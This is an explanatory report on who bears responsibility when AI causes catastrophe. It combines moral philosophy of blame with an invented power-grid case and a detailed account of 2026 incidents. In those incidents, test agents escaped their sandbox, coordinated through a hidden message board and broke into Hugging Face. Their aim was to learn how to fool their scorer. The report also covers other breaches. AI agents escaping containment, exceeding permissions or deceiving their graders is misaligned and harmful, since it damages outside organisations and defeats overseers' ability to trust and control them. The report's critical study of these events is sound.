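# Who is responsible when AI causes a catastrophe: the system, its developers, its deployers or governments?

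## What does it mean to be at fault for a catastrophe?

Who should answer for harm that an AI system helps cause is a question in moral philosophy, law and public policy. The candidates are the system, the people who built it, the people who deployed it, and the governments that allowed them to. The question matters most for catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

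In this report, a developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and decides how to test and release it. A deployer puts an AI system to use and decides what task it does, what it can access and how it is supervised. A developer that runs its own model is also a deployer. The user is the person who gives the system instructions in a particular case. Many of the hard cases involve AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to pursue a goal through many steps, without a human approving each step.

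When an AI system does damage, people tend to say that "the AI did it". That can be true about what happened but false about who is to blame, and people easily confuse the two. Accident investigators are familiar with this problem. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame.

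### The drunken captain

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story that uses the word "responsible" at nearly every step, with different meanings, and reprinted it in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). A sea captain in charge of a ship drinks every night of the voyage and loses the ship, with many deaths. He blames exceptional winter storms. Doctors judge him sane, a criminal court convicts him of negligence, and a civil court holds him liable for the loss of life and property.

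The storms were responsible in the causal sense because they contributed to the loss, though nobody thinks a storm deserves punishment. For this kind of responsibility, Porter and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, require only that an actor or event be *a* cause. They suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The storms and the captain's drinking both meet this test. A weak hull would too, if the ship had one and a stronger hull would have held.

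The captain was also responsible for his passengers before anything went wrong, because his job came with duties. This is called role responsibility, and it looks forward. The philosopher Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that it can be demanding, since a captain has to get the ship and the people aboard safely to their destination, not just try to. The difference between looking forward and looking back matters for organisations too. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* illustrates it with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister dead. One can ask what the marksmen and their commanders should answer for after the death, and also what they owed to bystanders, relatives and fellow officers before anyone fired.

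Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to accept punishment for it. Philosophers use "blameworthiness" for the kind of moral responsibility that makes blame fitting. The two often go together, but a person can owe compensation without deserving blame, or deserve blame for something legal.

The York group treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for either liability or blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter, uses two cases to show why. In the first, a scientist carrying a glass tube of toxin gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops the tube, killing her colleagues. In the second, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, also killing them. She is a cause of the deaths in both cases but is to blame only in the second.

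So "the AI did it" is often true in the same sense as "the storm did it". A separate question is whether an AI system could ever be responsible in the way the captain is. Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot, because present systems cannot choose to act differently. They also warn against confusing these senses of responsibility, since companies and officials can talk about a machine's responsibility to play down their own.

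### Control and knowledge

The usual account of what separates the terrorist from the stumbling scientist has two conditions, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes both as conditions that philosophers usually acknowledge. A person meets the control condition if she had an adequate degree of freedom in acting as she did, and the knowledge condition if her state of mind was such that others can properly hold her to account for the act and its consequences. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, the legal scholar Lacey (2015) finds much the same pair at the core of Hart's book, as a capacity to understand the considerations that bear on one's action and a capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Lacey traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

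The stumbling scientist does not meet the control condition. Suppose instead that a colleague had swapped the labels and she emptied the tube into a sink, believing it held water. She would have had full control over her action without knowing what was in the tube.

If she meets both conditions, she has to explain the outcome, but she isn't necessarily to blame for it, because she may have a good answer. A surgeon who knowingly causes pain to save a life has control and knowledge, and nobody blames her. Porter and colleagues therefore hold that a person is to blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people expect of one another.

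The knowledge condition cannot mean that only those who foresaw the exact disaster are to blame. If it did, the captain could escape by never thinking about the weather. Law and ordinary morality both relax it, by degrees:

- Someone who intends a harm, or knows that it will follow, meets the condition in full.
- Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harm. The reckless captain realises that drink may cost him the ship, and drinks anyway. He needs to know of the risk, and need not know that the harm will come.
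- Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable harm. The negligent captain never considers the danger. What counts is that a reasonable captain would have.

The last of these, negligence, is contested. If the danger never crossed his mind, what did he do wrong when he poured the drink? Some legal philosophers doubt that negligence should be a crime, and a few extend the doubt to civil claims. Hart's reply, which Greenberg discusses alongside Joseph Raz's in *What Does It Say About Me*, rests on the common view that responsibility requires the capacity to have done otherwise. A person who could have stopped to think, and had reason to, is not excused by his failure to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a more general dispute among philosophers over whether responsibility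 requires actual awareness that one's conduct is wrong, all things considered, or something weaker, such as the capacity to become aware of what makes it wrong.

Developers and deployers of AI will rarely have foreseen the particular sequence of steps that led to a disaster, so many of them are not to blame if blame requires actual awareness. If the capacity for awareness is enough, whether they are to blame depends on what they could have found out and how hard they looked.

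Someone can be legally liable for harm without being at fault, under either strict or vicarious liability. Strict liability applies however careful the person was, and the law often uses it for defective products. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, as when an employer has to pay for what an employee did at work. A court order to pay therefore does not by itself settle who was morally at fault.

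### Fault is not a fixed sum

Blaming the developer more for a catastrophe does not require blaming the deployer less. People often talk as if there were a fixed amount of blame to divide, and this mistake distorts arguments about AI more than most other arguments because so many parties are usually involved.

If two people each shoot a third, and either bullet alone would have killed, neither can claim that the other's shot halves his guilt. Each meant to kill, was free not to, and fired a deadly bullet, and the other's presence changes none of that. The same holds when one person acts through another. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that someone who causes another person's free act by intentionally creating the conditions for it can be fully blameworthy for that act without being the only one who is.

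Some laws already apply this principle. Australia's rules for heavy vehicles include a "chain of responsibility" that extends duties beyond the driver to others in the transport business. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022), which remarks that "responsibility is not a pie", applies the idea to military teams of people and machines.

There have been attempts to put numbers on all this. In the formal model of *Responsibility and blame*, a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

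$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act alone. If a window breaks only when two children's rocks both hit it, each throw is already decisive, so $k = 0$ and each child scores 1. The scores add up to 2, which no pie allows. If either rock would have broken the window, one must first take away the other child's throw, so $k = 1$ and each scores 1/2.

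That second result seems wrong for the two gunmen, because shooting together surely does not make either of them less guilty of murder. The model measures how close an act came to being decisive, which is only one of several factors in blame. It has other oddities, including one the paper acknowledges. It can assign two people 1/2 each even when one of them dumped 900 pounds of the offending material and intuitively should bear more responsibility. Still, the model is useful for showing that two parties can each be fully responsible for the same outcome.

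Unlike fault, a victim's financial loss is a fixed sum, but the law does not always divide it among the wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, a standard doctrine in American tort law, a victim who is owed \$100 can recover all of it from the one wrongdoer who can pay.

Other people's conduct is still relevant. A developer who had good reason to expect deployers to supervise an agent closely may have been reasonable in releasing it. If this excuses the developer, it does so because of what the developer knew and could expect, whether or not anyone else is to blame.

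When many people are at fault, it is also hard to say how much each contributed. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crewman had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had left out lights that the captain needed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats this as an example of the problem of many hands, in which several people are guilty but their shares of responsibility are hard to separate. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, lists the sinking as a possible example of a responsibility gap. Some writers use that term only when blame seems due for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it. Da Silva uses it more broadly, for any case in which the leading theories can assign less responsibility than strong intuitions demand. On his account, people were responsible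 for the sinking, but their combined responsibility did not cover all of the harm.

### Three routes to harm

An AI system can come to do harm in at least three ways, and control and knowledge fall in different places in each.

In the most familiar case, a person misuses the system by asking for help with an attack, and it complies. That person is an obvious wrongdoer who intended harm, and the remaining argument is about how easy everyone else made the attack.

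A system can also do a legitimate job badly. Da Silva repeats an example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. Its makers took great care to avoid missing cancers but much less care to avoid false alarms, which can also cause financial and emotional harm. No one wanted the false alarms, so the natural questions are how well the program was tested and whether the people relying on it knew about this weakness.

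In the third route, the system pursues its goal, perhaps very competently, by means that nobody ordered. This can happen because, as Porter and colleagues explain, machine learning lets a system reach a goal without explicit instructions for how to get there. Someone who tells a system to keep costs down does not list every method they would have forbidden. The user's request may have been entirely lawful, and the system may have fulfilled it in a narrow sense.

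The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. An engineer might call every case of the third kind an error, arguing that a well-made system would have stayed within bounds. The distinction is still useful because the excuses differ. Someone accused of an error can reply that the system usually works. In a case of the third kind, the excuse is "We never told it to do that", and its strength depends on what the speaker had reason to expect.

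### The grid case

The following case is invented. It takes the third route, and it puts some conduct worth questioning at almost every point in the chain.

A developer tests a new AI agent, sees it exceed its permissions in 3 of 1,000 runs, and releases it. A power company gives the agent a lawful task and, to save staff, switches off the setting that requires a person to approve each action. The year before, the government had dropped a rule on testing. While pursuing its task, the agent starts to cut power to a region. The engineer on duty has 90 seconds to intervene but doesn't stop it, and 4,000 people die in the outage.

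The agent is a candidate for blame because its action cut the power. If it cannot meet the conditions of control and knowledge, then, like the storm in Hart's story, it caused the harm but is not to blame for it, and we have to look for someone to blame among the people involved.

The developer had seen the agent exceed its permissions in three of 1,000 test runs. If runs in service resemble the tests and are independent of one another, the chance of at least one breach passes 50 per cent after 231 runs and reaches about 95 per cent after 1,000, so the developer could expect breaches. Whether it could expect a deadly one is less clear, since most ways of exceeding a permission kill nobody. If it recognised a serious risk and released the agent without good reason, it looks reckless. If it never considered what the three runs might mean on a power grid, it was negligent. The developer might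 argue in its defence that it expected customers to keep a person in the loop.

The power company removed the person who approved each of the agent's actions, and did so for money. It had the most direct control over what the agent could reach and who was watching. How much it knew depends on whether the developer told it about the three runs, which the case doesn't specify. The staff who typed in the task asked for nothing unlawful, so they are unlikely to be at fault unless they had some warning of their own. If holding the agent back would have prevented the deaths, and a person approving each action would have stopped the cut, then the developer's decision and the company's were both decisive, and neither can reduce its score below 1 by pointing to the other.

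The engineer is easy to blame because they were the last person who might have stopped it. Porter and colleagues describe this as a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a whole system, like the part of a car that gives way in a crash. Their test for a fair role is whether the person could practically perform it with the support available. Ninety seconds might be enough for someone with a clear alarm and one switch to throw, but not for someone who must first work out what the agent is doing.

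The government had a duty to protect the public, and a year earlier it had removed one of the protections, a testing rule. It gave the agent no task and had probably never heard of it. Its causal role is the hardest to establish, because the rule would have saved lives only if it had led someone to act on the three runs, and the developer already knew about those.

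## What happened when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The break-in did far less damage than the power cut in the grid case, but there is a long public record of what the agents did and what people at OpenAI decided.

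Most of that record comes from two documents dated 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company set the period they examined and could remove non-public information, and the two sides agreed not to cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The account of what OpenAI's staff did therefore comes mostly from the company, though outsiders have checked what the agents did.

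### The test and its missing safeguards

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

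OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it is hard to measure what a model can do if the model refuses to do it. It also ran the test without the system prompts and automatic reviewers that restrain its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a later experiment in which the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt.

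OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on this test. The purpose of the test is a weaker excuse for this omission, because a monitor that only reads the reasoning would not have made the agents look any less capable. OpenAI already used these monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the late-August versions, after OpenAI had spent weeks studying the incident, so the July versions might have done worse.

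### What the agents did and what people decided

The trouble began about two months before the break-in. OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages on an internal server and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | On-call staff investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
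| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Discovered the takeover, shut the server down and closed the weaknesses they knew of |
| 7–10 July | Rebuilt the message board, reached the internet again and collected Hugging Face passwords and keys | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Investigated a new alert, linked it to Hugging Face and told the public |

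At least two groups of staff, the team in late May and the on-call responders in June, had seen the agents' messages before the restart. Yet OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage. If so, ignorance may excuse a particular leader, but it is a much worse excuse for the company, whose own staff had the warning and did not get it to the people who needed it. The engineer in the grid case had 90 seconds to act, whereas whoever advised on 27 June against stopping the test did so two weeks before the break-in.

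Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials the agents had taken, and Hugging Face had already revoked them while dealing with the break-in.

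The attack was the agents' doing in the sense that no person chose it. They were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. But the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited that way, so many agents had an impossible task, and they rarely gave up. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One held back from what it called "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Whether such statements could make an agent blameworthy is a separate question.

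People had still shaped the agents' inclinations. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by searching for hidden files and scoring code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to try the same thing in July. OpenAI made this finding only after the July incident but could have looked earlier, which is relevant to whether it was negligent.

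### What the agents were after

According to the first accounts, the agents stole the answers to their test. Law professor Gabriel Weil described it that way in July in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*. So did Fortune (2026), which quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags for all their tasks within hours of setting up the message board, days before they attacked Hugging Face. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get its flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compares them to students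 who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it out. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their flags, so they could have handed them in and passed.

The later account should stand as the main explanation because it rests on the agents' own messages and reasoning, which outsiders had not seen in July. The earlier one is still partly true. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, lists the search for solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons, and in August OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver". The evidence also has a weakness, because the investigators had far too much text to read themselves and left much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that its readings were often biased towards the agent whose transcript it was reading.

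The correction matters for responsibility because it suggests different precautions. Hiding the answers better might stop agents that only wanted answers, but these agents already had them and were attacking the means of checking their work. In the transcripts the investigators saw, the agents tampered with records to trick an automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Either way, a developer that relies on such records to supervise its agents has reason to worry.

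### Other breaches

Anthropic, another large AI developer, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). The tests dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In October, McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* reported that other companies' models had also hacked firms and interfered with government websites without their makers' knowledge.

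An earlier breach, in Australia, took much longer to become public. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* describes the agent's task as research into public spending on health. This case is closer to the grid case than the Hugging Face attack is, because such research is less obviously dangerous than the Hugging Face agent's task of attacking software.

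OpenAI had noted the breach by 12 August, according to documents covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred. It told them in a five-paragraph email to an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September and said he did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

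There may be many more cases. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but made only 27 cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News. No court has tested that claim. If it's right, OpenAI chose which incidents to make public, so the known ones aren't a reliable basis for estimating how often agents get out of control.

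### How far this was from a catastrophe

None of these breaches was a catastrophe. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production machines, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says they also reached five customer datasets. The breach created a lot of work for the company's engineers, but there are no reports of deaths or injuries. Weil called the harm "non-catastrophic, compensable".

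He also argues that the same escape could have gone much worse if the agents had targeted critical infrastructure. He writes that their narrow goal was the only barrier left once OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and the sandbox had failed. This is a good reason to take the incident seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely the worse outcome is. The transcripts don't show whether an agent that will break into a database for a test score would keep going when people's lives are at stake.

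The record is much better evidence on the conduct of developers. It shows that a company saw its agents exceed their permissions, fixed the particular weakness and carried on, much as the developer in the grid case did after its three bad runs. The record doesn't help divide fault between companies, because in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had built the model, deployed it and set the task. OpenAI had no customer, like the power company in the grid case, whose supervision it could claim to have relied on.

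### What the companies, victims and senators said

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It described the models' actions as misaligned, meaning that they departed from the goals of the tasks it had set, and spoke of dangerous actions "that no human directed". No human directed the attack, but people did decide to run the test without monitors and to restart it. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter public statement that day it wrote that they "should have", thereby admitting that somebody fell short.

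OpenAI called the Medicare breach unintentional and apologised for the delay in disclosing it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured tests. A misconfiguration is a human error, even if it sounds like a technical fault, so this explanation implies that the staff who set up the tests were responsible.

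Hugging Face had the clearest grievance, but its head, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time. He also said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks.

Some senators were less patient at a hearing on 30 September. The Republican Josh Hawley said that AI developers should pay for the harm their products do, as other manufacturers must. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the Democrat Andy Kim thought voluntary measures were too weak to protect critical infrastructure. Another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that the White House had just announced, arguing that a company could simply stop being morally bound.

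News broke the same day that LASST, an AI safety nonprofit, had sued OpenAI. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" in a filing quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit has no merit. California sued the company on 16 November, seeking changes to its business practices. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed above safety, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on either case.

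OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that California seemed to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it may hurt OpenAI's defence against blame, because the more widely developers knew of the problem, the harder it is for any of them to call a break-in unforeseeable.

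## Can an AI system itself be at fault?

Most philosophers say that existing AI systems cannot be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) reports wide agreement that current computer technologies are not moral agents in the sense of being able to bear moral responsibility. But much of the argument for this view predates AI agents that write out reasons before they act, so it is worth checking against what such agents did in 2026.

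The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To deserve blame, one must be able to understand reasons, including moral ones, and act on them.
2. One must also control what one does.
3. On some versions, one must be able to suffer, or to answer to others for one's conduct.
4. Present AI systems fail at least one of these conditions.
5. So present AI systems don't deserve blame.

Anyone who wants to blame an AI system has to show that it meets every condition for blame or that the ones it fails are unnecessary. Consciousness is the most disputed condition. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp, which holds that a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent through rationality, interaction and judgement about norms. It also describes a sceptical camp, which says that AI systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

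### Can it respond to reasons?

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it by giving it good reasons. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, the stranger's sore arms are not a reason for the robot, because nothing matters to it.

Véliz was writing about programs that sort job candidates or filter spam. The claim about persuasion fits those programs well but fits language models badly, because an argument in plain English often changes what a language model does without anyone rewriting its program. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input and that the model still doesn't care about anything. That may be right, but the objection would then be about whether the system has an inner life, which is much harder to test than how it responds.

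The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known account of responding to reasons in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process that led to an act, such as ordinary deliberation as opposed to hypnosis. The process must be receptive to reasons, meaning that an agent using it would recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. It must also be reactive, meaning that in at least one possible situation it would lead the agent to act on a good reason to do otherwise. They deliberately require little reactivity, because a weak-willed person who sees an excellent reason and ignores it is still to blame. Finally, the process must be the agent's own, which depends partly on the agent seeing itself as a fair target for other people's praise and anger.

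The Hugging Face agents do surprisingly well on the first two counts. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, which looks like receptivity, and a few refused to take part, which looks like some reactivity. One agent objected but then gave in to another agent's deadline, although it had received no information that answered its objection. Giving in need not excuse it, since we also blame people who give in to pressure.

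There are two reasons to be careful here. First, a model that learned from human writing will produce moral statements where a person would have written them, and it is hard to tell whether such a statement affects what the model does next or just accompanies it. Second, the agents' conduct depended a lot on their setting, since the models were far less likely to attack infrastructure under ChatGPT's usual software. If a person's scruples changed that much with their setting, we would doubt that the scruples were really their own.

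In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues against blaming language models, mainly on the grounds that they don't own their actions. On this view, a responsible agent makes commitments and recognises its actions as its own, but a model isn't committed to any of its words, which have only borrowed meaning, like the words in a book. An objection that lapses at a six-minute deadline is certainly a poor example of a commitment. Still, the doubt about whether an AI's reasons are its own is better founded than the claim that AI can't respond to reasons at all, which now looks like the weakest part of the case.

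### Does it control what it does?

The classic argument that computers lack the right kind of control comes from Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006). Johnson lists five conditions for judging an action morally: the agent has internal mental states, it does something outwardly, the mental states cause the behaviour, the behaviour has an effect, and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers meet the last four fairly easily but, in Johnson's view, fail the first, because the mental states must include an "intending to act" that comes from the agent's freedom.

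Johnson explains this with two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots at her, and Jack doesn't. Only John forms an intention to act, and Johnson traces this difference to the men's freedom.

Language-model agents can differ in much the same way. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Two agents with the same model and the same instructions can therefore act differently, with one attacking and the other refusing. Keshet denies that this randomness amounts to choice, which seems right, because rolling a die to decide whether to shoot would not have made John any freer.

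This argument defeats only one defence of machine freedom. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think that people can act freely even if earlier causes settle everything they do. They don't base human freedom on randomness, so showing that randomness can't make machines free doesn't refute their view. Keshet also rejects the compatibilist defence, but that needs a separate argument about what freedom requires.

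Johnson also claims more than her argument supports. She says we can't know whether the unpredictability of computers is, or ever will be, like that of humans in the way that matters morally. If so, we can't tell whether computers could ever be independent moral agents, yet she concludes that they never can be.

Another objection is that engineers gave the machine its capacities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä hold that this origin undermines a robot's autonomy. OpenAI's research model is an example, since training had reinforced its attempts to cheat. People don't choose their upbringing either, so being shaped by others can't be enough of an excuse on its own. But a person usually has many influences and years to reconsider them, whereas a single company designed, and could have stopped, the process that shaped this model.

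Calling AI agents "autonomous" does little to settle whether they can be at fault. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) examines agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, and suggests that their ability to select targets independently raises the question of whether they have the freedom that responsibility requires. But engineers use "autonomous" for a machine that works without a person directing it. Véliz points out that a tornado also acts without human help, and no one takes that as a sign of moral agency.

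### Does it have to be able to suffer?

Véliz's main argument is that a being without feelings can't be a moral agent. She imagines a "moral zombie", a creature that behaves exactly as we do, giving to charity or betraying its friends, but has no experiences. She argues that it couldn't understand what it means to inflict pain, because that requires having felt pain. Without feelings, it also couldn't value anything and so couldn't act for moral reasons.

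It is not obvious that so much feeling is necessary. To see why it must not cut the power, the agent in the grid case would need to grasp that people will die and that this outweighs its task. It may not need to have been cold or frightened to grasp that. Véliz has a better case on motivation, because it is unclear why the deaths would matter to an agent without any feelings, rather than being one more number in a calculation.

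If being at fault requires the ability to feel, no one has shown that current AI systems meet that condition. Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says the same is true of rocks, and puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms do feel. A language model's reports of guilt or distress don't meet that burden, because it learned from human writing about these feelings and could produce such reports without having them.

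Punishment raises a related problem. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. He argues that we can't hold the machine responsible because we can't punish it, in a passage quoted by Danaher (2017) in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* gives as a reason that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. This objection wouldn't apply to a robot that could suffer, but such a robot would have its own claims to protection, and armies would lose much of the moral case for sending it to fight in place of soldiers.

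However, a wrongdoer can be guilty even when nobody can punish him, as a murderer who has died still is. Sparrow could answer that punishment could once have affected the murderer, but could never have affected any present machine. That answer depends on whether machines can suffer, so the argument from punishment isn't independent of the argument about feeling.

Some writers think that punishing machines would make sense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes human guilt as partly a way of correcting errors, since criticism leads us to revise how we understood a situation in which we chose badly. It argues that useful robots would need a similar process, which blame could trigger. Developers already change a model's behaviour by training it further, much as we adjust a thermostat by recalibrating it. But calling that training "punishment" adds little unless the machine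 is someone who can take the criticism to heart.

It's also unclear what to punish. Nearly all of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same research model. The wrongdoer could be the model or the individual run of it, which may have ended before anyone noticed the attack. A penalty on the model would fall equally on any of its runs that had refused to take part.

### Accountable without being responsible

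One way around these disputes is to stop requiring a mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call something an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It responds to its surroundings (interactivity).
- It can change its state without outside prompting (autonomy).
- It can change the rules by which it changes (adaptability).

"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" counts a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. The paper defines good and evil by a threshold on what we can observe. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

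This standard is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on what the agent felt. If the threshold in the grid case is that the agent must stay within its permissions, the agent crossed it in three of the 1,000 test runs. Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think we can hold a dog accountable by correcting it, even though we don't hold it responsible, and that we can likewise modify or delete an artificial agent that behaves badly. They see it as an advantage that we would feel less pressure to insist on finding a guilty human.

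Their approach gives engineers a reason to deal with a dangerous system directly, without waiting for philosophers to settle what consciousness is. But it doesn't answer the question of who was at fault. If a dog bites a child, the dog may be put down, but the parents will still want to know why its owner let it off the lead. Reducing the pressure to find a guilty human is not an advantage when a human is guilty. The same encyclopedia entry records the objection that treating computers as moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them, and leaves open who should make amends.

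### The comparison with companies

We blame companies even though they don't feel pain, which is a problem for the view that blame requires feelings. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that some organised groups are moral agents, and that their responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), List points out that companies and AI systems are both goal-directed agents that aren't human, and tentatively defends the view that AI systems might, under certain conditions, be responsible too.

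The comparison challenges Véliz's position. If a company can be blameworthy without feelings of its own, an AI system's lack of feelings can't settle whether it can be blamed. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that companies are the wrong model because they differ from AI agents in ways that matter to responsibility. One clear difference is that a company thinks through people who understand reasons and can feel ashamed. When the public blames the company or a court fines it, those people decide what to change. The people who build and run an AI agent are not part of it in this way.

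List also proposes that regulators allow AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or if someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, thinks that requiring moral AI is too demanding given present technology, when there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that agreements to transfer liability work only by applying existing norms for groups, so they don't show that AI needs special ones. In the grid case, such an agreement could have settled before the outage whether the developer or the power company would pay, but it wouldn't have made the agent any more or less to blame.

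### A guilty machine would not clear its makers

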